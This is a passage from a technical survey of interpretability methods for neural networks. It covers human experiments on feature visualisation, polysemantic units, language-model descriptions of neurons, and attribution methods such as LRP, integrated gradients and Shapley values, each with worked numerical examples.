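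Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiment of this kind on units inside a network rather than at its output. The units were channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that excited a channel very strongly and one that had the opposite effect, and had to pick the one that excited it. The screen also showed nine reference images for each end of the channel's activation range. In some trials the references were generated by the Fourier method, and in others they were photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline.

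The ten participants chose correctly in 82% (±4) of trials with generated images and 92% (±2) with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Guessing would give 50%, and participants who saw no reference images did little better. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew convolutional networks well. It also varied the number of reference images. With one strongly exciting image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for a generated image. With all eighteen references, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for generated images, so extra photographs helped more than extra generated images. The 72% is well below the 82% in the first experiment, so the size of the benefit from generated images is uncertain.

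Critics had suspected that publications show only the units with the clearest images. Participants did slightly better on channels that *Feature Visualization* had picked out as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people explain a unit mainly to understand how it behaves on natural images. That reply is fair if the aim is to predict which photographs excite a unit. But a person can match one photograph of a dog to nine others without knowing what about dogs excites the unit.

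### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

As in the example of the lawn mower on grass, generated images are supposed to be better at this because an image built from scratch should contain only what the unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim, again on GoogLeNet. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, and covered a square patch in one copy where this reduced the activation most and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more.

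The experiment used five kinds of reference, including photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 250 who passed attention checks, 50 for each kind of reference. Two of the researchers also did every version of the task to show how well careful experts could do.

| References shown | Online participants | Two experts |
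|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 68% (±4) | 69% (±5) |
| Photographs | 67% (±3) | 73% (±3) |
| Five photographs and four generated images | 67% (±3) | 68% (±4) |
| Photographs blurred except at one patch | 66% (±3) | 70% (±4) |
| None | 60% (±3) | 62% (±3) |

Every kind of reference helped a little, and generated images helped no more than the others. Simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer region.

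The task was hard even for the people who designed it, so a small advantage could have gone undetected. The patches all had the same size and shape, and often could not cover exactly the part that drove the unit. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they excited the unit. Still, if generated images isolated the cause of a unit's response as well as their supporters believed, they should have shown some advantage over photographs.

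### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Larger networks might have been easier to interpret, because a network with more units can give each feature its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs on nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

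With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time whichever network the unit came from. Neither the size of the network nor the amount of training data made a practical difference, and people did worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Photographs were more helpful than generated images for every network on which the two were compared. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test generated images for the transformers, because they found no method they could justify for making them. Generated images were more helpful for a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still better.

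The figure of 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs were among those that excited the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested slightly less extreme photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, with the same references. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were generated images.

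This harder test would be unfair if a unit did one thing at its very highest activations and something else just below them. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, since the activations tapered off smoothly with no separate peak at the top. Even if units did behave that way, the result would be a reason not to rely on extreme images, because people could learn little from them about a unit's response to most photographs.

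All three studies generated their images with the Fourier method or an adaptation of it, and newer methods may do better. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate images from VITAL and older methods, and to describe some of them in a word or short phrase. The descriptions of VITAL's images were much closer to the true class than those of the older methods' images. This is good evidence that people can recognise what VITAL's images depict, but they could do so and still not know when a unit will respond.

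### Whether the network treats generated images like photographs

A generated image and a photograph can both excite the "cat" output for different reasons. If the generated image shows how the network recognises cats in photographs, the two should excite many of the same units in the layers before the output. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using GoogLeNet's output classes and images from the Fourier method.

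At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a class's generated image and those for its photographs. A high correlation means that mostly the same units were strongly active for both. They then rescaled the correlation so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a generated cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in edges and textures, but the mismatch extended to layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

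Part of the gap could be harmless. Photographs of cats also share things other than cats, such as sofas and indoor lighting, so an image that isolated one decisive feature would score below 1. But that image should still excite the units that detect the feature, so a score near 0 in the middle layers is hard to explain this way. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on every new method. A good score would mean less for VITAL than for most methods, because VITAL matches the activations of photographs, which is close to what the check measures.

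Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. An outside auditor should therefore not rely on the visualisations.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect search would find only the peak of a unit's activation, which reveals little about the unit's response to other inputs. Two units with a single input x between 0 and 1 are enough to show this:

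f(x) = x

g(x) = max(0, 20x − 19)

For inputs between 0 and 1, the rectifier units f(x) = max(0, x) and g(x) = max(0, 20x − 19) both have their lowest output, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. Someone who knows only these two inputs and the outputs they produce cannot tell the units apart. But at x = 0.9, f gives 0.9, close to its maximum, while g gives 0.

Any single guess about the output at 0.9 must therefore be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of the two units. Guessing 0.5 for every input, without looking at the images, is never wrong by more than 0.5.

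*Don't trust your eyes* proves a general version of this result. Suppose a fixed rule uses a unit's minimum and maximum (the two inputs and the two outputs) to predict its output for every other input. Then for any unit, there is another with the same minimum and maximum for which the rule's largest error is at least half the distance between the lowest and highest outputs. Always guessing the halfway value would do as well. The theorem holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only rise as their inputs rise, like f and g. No rule can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether an output is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At 0.9, for example, f is closer to its maximum and g to its minimum.

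Extra knowledge about the function can help. If the person knew that neither unit's output could rise faster than its input, she could rule out g, leaving only f. For images, which have many thousands of inputs, a known limit on how fast the output can change helps only if the limit is strict, and even then it allows only the weaker kind of prediction.

The theorem is about worst-case guarantees. It implies that neither a better image prior nor a better search can make generated images reliable for a network about which nothing else is known. It does not show that the images are useless, and people in the experiments did predict activations better than chance. It also gives no reason to prefer photographs as such, since the few photographs that excite a unit most also show only the top of its range.

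The input that excites a unit most may not look like the inputs that normally excite it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) repeat Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A search for the unit's optimal input may return a plain grey square, because grey is the most probable value for each individual pixel. But random noise almost never makes every pixel grey at once.

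### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several kinds of input with no obvious connection, like the GoogLeNet unit for animal faces and car bodies. Language models have such units too. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting polysemantic units into simpler parts, gives three examples from one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. One unit responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose.

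The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), a network that needs more features than it has units stores them as overlapping directions, each spread over several units. For example, a layer with two units could represent a cat by the activations (1, 0), a car by (0, 1) and lettering by (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to both cats and lettering, which are unrelated, and the second to both cars and lettering.

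Rewarding variety among the images generated for a unit should help to reveal all of its meanings. In the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues set that reward as high as they could for each unit while ensuring that the images still excited it at least as strongly as any photograph did. People still did better with photographs. Since people beat chance on the easy task, single units probably carry some meaning that people can grasp, but Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the network may store much of its information in combinations of units.

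### Using the images to form hypotheses

*Feature Visualization* itself warned that the images alone would never give a satisfactory understanding. Despite their criticism, Geirhos and colleagues call the images useful. They recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods, such as looking at real examples from a dataset.

Looking at generated images and photographs side by side is not enough, though. In the experiment with covered patches, people who saw both kinds did no better than people who saw only photographs. The generated videos described earlier were useful because Nguyen and colleagues then changed a real video by shuffling its frames and measured what happened.

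Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research has too often skipped this step, partly because an attractive picture gives a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They want researchers to turn their intuitions from pictures into hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. They also warn against assuming that a unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour just because its image is easy to name.

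*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that addresses this second point. One unit near the end of a ResNet-50 seemed to respond to cats' eyes. If the network uses that response to recognise cats, removing the unit should make it worse at recognising cats in particular. Removing the unit lowered accuracy mainly for cats and their relatives.

### Describing units in words and testing the descriptions

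A large network has far too many units for people to study one by one. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their experiment on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Language models can do the work much more cheaply, and a program can check a written description of a unit by testing its predictions on new inputs.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) traces most of this work to a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. They ran a collection of texts through GPT-2, an early language model, and recorded each unit's activations. They then gave GPT-4, a much larger model, the passages that activated a unit most, and it wrote a description of what those passages had in common. GPT-4 also predicted the unit's activations from the description, and they scored the description by how accurate those predictions were.

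A polysemantic unit needs more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into clusters and describes each cluster. As a control, the study gave units the descriptions of other units, and the scores fell markedly, as expected. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from broad guesses, splits them into simple ideas and groups these into distinct meanings. It then repeatedly rewrites each description, using the unit's measured activations as feedback.

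Other recent methods test a description on newly made images. Ji and colleagues first drop units whose strongest responses hardly stand out from their typical ones. For each remaining unit, their program takes the 20 photographs that excite it most, crops them to the region that matters, clusters the crops and picks the words that best fit each cluster. A text-to-image model then draws new pictures from those words. The score, called the activation rate, is the share of these pictures that excite the unit more than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit, "curly dense coat" scored 98% and "small round beards" scored 26%. Both descriptions came from photographs that excited the unit strongly, so only the new pictures distinguished the good description from the bad one.

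On a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But the program discards every description that scores below the average and then recalculates the average, which is bound to raise it. Without this step the average was 73%, which is a better measure of how good the initial descriptions are. Discarding descriptions is still useful in practice, since a researcher would rather have no description of a unit than a wrong one.

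In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They used an encoding model, a network trained to predict each neuron's response to an image, to find the 15 ImageNet photographs that should excite each neuron most. One AI model captioned the photographs and summarised what the captions had in common, and another generated new images from the summary. A program then shifted, rotated and resized each new image to suit the neuron.

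For 96.1% of the 205 neurons from V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, the best new image produced a higher predicted response than 95% of natural images. When the program adjusted random photographs in the same way, this happened for only 8.8% of the neurons, so the adjustments alone cannot explain the result. The program's descriptions of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, also matched earlier findings. They mentioned edges at particular angles, like the one that excited Hubel and Wiesel's cell, although nobody had told the program to look for edges.

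Lad and colleagues tested the images on the encoding model, not on monkeys. They also point out that the models used to write captions, generate images and predict responses were all trained on similar photographs, so their outputs may match one another better than they match the neurons. The random photographs did far worse on the same encoding model, which partly addresses this concern, but the method might still fail on unfamiliar kinds of image.

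Neither of these tests would catch a description that is too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, every generated picture of a poodle will excite it, and the description "poodle" will get a perfect score. Finding the mistake requires pictures that the description leaves out, such as other breeds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test, which check whether a score gets worse when a description covers too few inputs or too many. Most of the common scores fail at least one of these checks, including the two used in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Both of those compare a unit's activations on text that fits the description with its activations on other text.

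## Tracing an output back to the input

Feature visualisations and written descriptions summarise how a unit behaves over many inputs. Attribution scores the features of a single input (pixels, words or columns of a spreadsheet) for their part in a single output, such as the "cat" score for one photograph. Most methods aim for scores with a particular total:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f(x) is the output for the input x, x′ is the baseline, φᵢ is the score of feature i and d is the number of features. If the baseline is a black image whose "cat" output is near zero, the feature scores add up to approximately f(x).

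Infinitely many sets of scores add up to the right total, so a method needs further rules to pick one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) organises the methods by five choices: the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path along which the input changes from the baseline to x, the altered inputs on which the network runs, and the quantity passed back through the layers. Each choice affects what the scores mean, and people looking at a heat map rarely know which choices produced it.

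### The slope at the input

A score can describe how the output would change, or it can describe where the present output came from. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments, A and B:

capital after ten years = 1.05 × A + 10 × B

Someone who puts $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B ends up with $105,000 + $10,000 = $115,000. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into B. But most of the final capital came from A.

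Gradient saliency reports slopes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for networks trained on ImageNet:

saliency of a pixel = the largest |∂S/∂x| among its three colour values

S is the raw score of the class, so the number measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass gives the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the steepest slopes to lie on the object, and they used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on class labels, not on the positions of objects.

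Montavon and colleagues point out that the squares of these slopes add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the output. A saliency map of a handwritten 3 therefore shows which pixels to change to make the image more or less like a 3, rather than why the network currently classifies it as a 3.

Gradient times input is the simplest attempt to explain the output itself:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

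For the investments, it gives $105,000 and $10,000, as it should. The scores also add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. In other networks the method can fail completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, but the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0, even though x is the only input and changing it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This problem, called saturation, can affect any network whose output has levelled off, because a slight change to the input then does not change the output.

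### The backward pass at a rectifier

Two early methods modify the gradient at the rectifiers. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) explains how the rules differ. Backpropagation passes a signal from the layer above through a rectifier only if the rectifier's input was positive. DeconvNet passes the signal only if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the rectifier's input. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive.

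| Rectifier | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| on | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| off | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| off | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this step, DeconvNet computes the ordinary gradient. It also relies on max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small area, to direct the signal to the right place in the image. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without these layers and wanted a method that did not need them.

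Blocking negative signals removes evidence against the class, and the resulting numbers have no clear meaning. In the one-input example, the signal that reaches the rectifier is −1, so both methods give 0 for every x, even at x = 0.5, where the function is rising. Guided backpropagation also fails a basic test described later, because its maps hardly change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

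### A coarse map from a late layer

Grad-CAM does not go all the way back to the pixels. It adds together the coarse maps from the channels of a late convolutional layer:

heat map at position p = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p)), where αₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) over all positions

Aₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and αₖ estimates how much the class score S rises when that channel becomes slightly more active. Suppose a channel for ears has a weight αₖ of 0.4 and a channel for cushions has a weight of −0.2. At a position where their activations are 5 and 1, the map's value is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 6, the sum is −1.2, and the rectifier replaces it with 0. The program then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.

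The values in a Grad-CAM map do not add up to the class score, and the final rectifier hides evidence against the class. Averaging each channel's gradients over the image also discards information about position. If activity in a channel raises the class score in one part of the image and lowers it in another, the average gradient may be close to zero. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position.

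### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output as a quantity to share out. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its own activation. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ)] · Rₖ

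Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the layer below, wⱼₖ is the weight between them and bₖ is the bias of unit k. Implementations add a small number, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so this basic rule is called ε-LRP.

A network with two inputs shows how it works:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the "sum" unit outputs 3 and the "difference" unit outputs 1, so y = 4. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to the sum unit, so they receive 2 and 1 of its relevance. They contributed 2 and −1 to the difference unit, so they receive 2 and −1. The totals are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

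Gradient times input gives the same result. Both units are on, so the gradient is (2, 0), and multiplying by the inputs gives (4, 0). Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result in every network whose only nonlinear functions are rectifiers. The basic rule therefore has the saturation problem too. In the one-input example, it gives x a score of 0 and assigns the entire output to the constant 1.

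Other versions of LRP treat excitation and inhibition separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [α · aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − β · aⱼwⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁻] · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative weights. Raising α and β together puts more negative relevance into the map. When Montavon and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, α = 1 gave no negative relevance, while α = 2 gave 5% of the total, in sensible places such as a gap in the loop of an 8. With α = 3 the share rose to 30% and the negative relevance looked random. Gradient times input gave 38%, far more than the share of pixels that counted against the digit.

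Choosing α by the look of the maps is risky, for the reasons that apply to attractive visualisations, but the version with α = 1 and β = 0 also has a theoretical basis, called deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at one point. If the function is zero at that point, x̃, the slopes alone account for the output:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

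Each term is the score of one feature, and x̃ is the root point. Ideally, the root point resembles x but lacks whatever made the output positive, like the same photograph without the cat. A whole network may have no such point near x. For a ReLU network without biases, a point close to zero can always serve as the root point, but it does not resemble x, and the resulting scores are gradient times input.

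Deep Taylor decomposition finds a root point for one unit at a time. It shrinks only the inputs that excite the unit, until the unit switches off. At (2, 1), only x₁ excites the difference unit, which switches off when x₁ falls from 2 to 1, so the root point is (1, 1). Here x₁ scores 1, and x₂ scores 0 because it has not changed. Both inputs excite the sum unit, so its root point is (0, 0) and the scores are 2 and 1. The totals are now 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which again add up to 4.

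The derivation requires zero or negative biases, and the pixel layer needs its own rule because pixel values have fixed limits. PatternAttribution, which the next section covers, estimates the direction of the root point from data. Practitioners also use different rules for different layers. For example, *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) uses the basic rule for fully connected layers and the α and β rule for convolutional ones.

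### Measuring change from a baseline

DeepLIFT avoids the saturation problem by comparing the network's run on the input with its run on a baseline. At each nonlinear function, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the one-input example, as x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the rectifier's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is ½. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1.

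Ancona and colleagues show that three of these methods differ only in the number they use in place of the slope at each nonlinear function σ, where z is the function's input and z′ is its input for the baseline:

- Gradient times input uses the true slope, σ′(z).
- Basic LRP uses σ(z) / z.
- DeepLIFT uses [σ(z) − σ(z′)] / (z − z′).

For a rectifier, σ(z) / z equals the true slope, so the first two methods agree. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that equals ½ at zero, so σ(z) / z becomes enormous when z is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues found that basic LRP then gave meaningless maps.

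Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient of the whole network along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from x′ to x. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In the two-input example with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is larger than x₂ all along the line. Both units stay on, the gradient is always (2, 0), and the scores are again (4, 0).

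A program approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to the change in the output. They applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, they found a design flaw after noticing that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the scores showed that the network had learned to associate the word "charles" with yes-or-no questions.

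### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion needs no gradients. The experimenter covers one part of the input, runs the network again and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

In the two-input example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 4 to 1, and setting x₂ to 0 leaves it at 4, so the scores are (3, 0), which add up to 3 rather than 4. The result for an image also depends on the size of the patch. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, the map centred on the main subject only when the patches were large. The method is slow because the network must be run separately for each patch, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 3,136 patches of four by four pixels.

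LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers many parts at once. Alber describes the procedure for a photograph. The program divides the picture into segments of similar colour, makes 1,000 copies in which a random selection of segments is blank, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a simple additive model to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Each zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is blank, so φᵢ estimates how much the output rises when that segment appears. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, which can change the scores. The two-input example has only four possible copies, and if all four have equal weight, the fit gives (3.5, 0.5). If the copy with both inputs missing has no weight, because it is so unlike the original, the fit gives (3, 0), the same as occlusion.

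Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Features take the place of members, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The last bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the set S. The factor before it is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average, over all possible orders, of the amount it adds when features are included one at a time.

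With a baseline of zero, the inputs in the two-input example can arrive in two orders. If x₁ arrives first, the output goes from 0 to 4 and stays there when x₂ arrives, so x₁ adds 4 and x₂ adds 0. If x₂ arrives first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and then to 4, so x₂ adds 1 and x₁ adds 3. The average is 3.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of features, which is generally impractical for more than about 20 features. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or approximating them. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of additive model as LIME, but with weights that make its scores equal the Shapley values when it uses every possible set. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models made of decision trees.

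### The same total, shared differently

Three answers for the two-input example each add up to 4. Gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients give (4, 0), Shapley values give (3.5, 0.5), and deep Taylor decomposition gives (3, 1). All three answers are calculated correctly, and they differ because the two inputs interact.

On its own, x₁ produces an output of 4, and x₂ on its own produces 1. Together they produce 4 and not 5, so the interaction is worth −1. It arises in the difference unit. When x₁ is 0, that unit is off, and x₂ cannot lower its output. When x₁ is 2, the unit is on, and x₂ takes 1 away from it. The methods assign this −1 to different inputs:

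| Method | Who bears the −1 | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, basic LRP, integrated gradients | x₂ | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Shapley values | half each | (3.5, 0.5) | 4 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | x₁ | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Occlusion | both, in full | (3, 0) | 3 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ because they evaluate the network at different inputs. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together, so the difference unit is always on and the two effects of x₂ cancel. Shapley values also use the point (0, 1), where the difference unit is off and x₂ adds 1. If x₁ is never zero in the data, the network's response at that point may be of little interest.

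*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) analyses fourteen methods by how each allocates interaction effects among the features. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) report a separate interaction term instead of allocating these effects. In this example, such a report could give 4 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −1 for their interaction.

No set of scores for individual features can replace such a report. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, removing x₂ leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 4. Scores that match the two single removals must be 3 and 0, which add up to 3 rather than 4. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they study predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only when the model behaves linearly.

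### Axioms

Since nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, some researchers start from properties that any good method should have and look for methods that have them. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to this approach after finding that experiments could not separate the errors of an attribution method from those of the network. Four of the properties, or axioms, are used most often:

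- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature has a non-zero score. A companion axiom says that a feature the function does not depend on scores zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input also give the same scores.
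- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they receive equal scores.

Completeness is most important when the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. It also implies sensitivity, because when only one feature has changed, that feature has to account for the whole difference in the output.

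Implementation invariance is less obvious. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), f and g both output 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g, because it averages the slope at each rectifier separately and the rectifiers are in different places in f and g. This example shows that DeepLIFT's standard rule is not implementation invariant, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as invariant in one of their tables.

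LRP's result depends on how it treats the biases. The basic rule assigns each bias its share of the relevance and gives (3, −1) for both networks, so it passes this test, but the scores add up to 2 instead of 1. If the rule divides the biases' shares among the inputs, the scores add up to 1 but differ between the networks, as DeepLIFT's do.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
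|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes |
| Gradient times input | in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases | in the same cases | yes |
| DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | no | no | no |
| LRP | yes, if biases keep no relevance | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |
| DeepLIFT | yes, unless the network multiplies features together | yes, with the same exception | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
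| Occlusion | no | yes | yes |
| LIME | depends on the weighting | depends on the samples | yes |
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | no | depends on the network | depends on the layer |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also satisfy symmetry. Integrated gradients is a path method, meaning it adds up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always satisfies symmetry. Shapley values average over many routes, each changing one feature at a time, and the average satisfies symmetry even though the individual routes do not.

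The axioms therefore do not settle the choice between (4, 0) and (3.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the output, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, but someone who prefers the equal split can reject one of those axioms.

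### What the baseline stands for

The axioms also don't specify which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey show how much the attributions depend on this choice, using the function f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (½, ½), since neither feature has any effect without the other. From (1, 0) it gives (0, 1), because only x₂ has changed. The first result explains why the output is 1 rather than 0, its value when both features are missing, while the second explains what x₂ adds when x₁ is already present.

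The same is true of photographs. If the baseline for the cat on the sofa is a black image, both the cat and the sofa can receive credit. If the baseline is the same photograph with the cat edited out, integrated gradients gives the sofa's pixels zero credit because they have not changed, however much the network relies on sofas. That baseline is therefore poor for testing whether the network has learned to recognise furniture.

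Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no information and gives an output near zero. A low output is not enough on its own, because an adversarial example can also produce one, and the attributions would then reflect the alterations hidden in that example. For images they use a black image, and for text they set the numbers that represent each word to zero.

With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients gives the fur of a black cat a score of zero. Other possible baselines include a blurred copy of the photograph and the average training image. Expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, so it compares the input with typical images instead of a blank one.

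Shapley values require a similar choice about how to define v(S), the output when some features are absent. One option replaces the absent features with values from a baseline or from other examples, regardless of the values of the present features. The other averages the output over examples that have the same values for the present features. Suppose a model's output is x₁, its average output is 0, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. At (1, 1), the first option gives scores of (1, 0), because the model ignores x₂. The second gives (½, ½), because in the data either feature is enough to determine the output.

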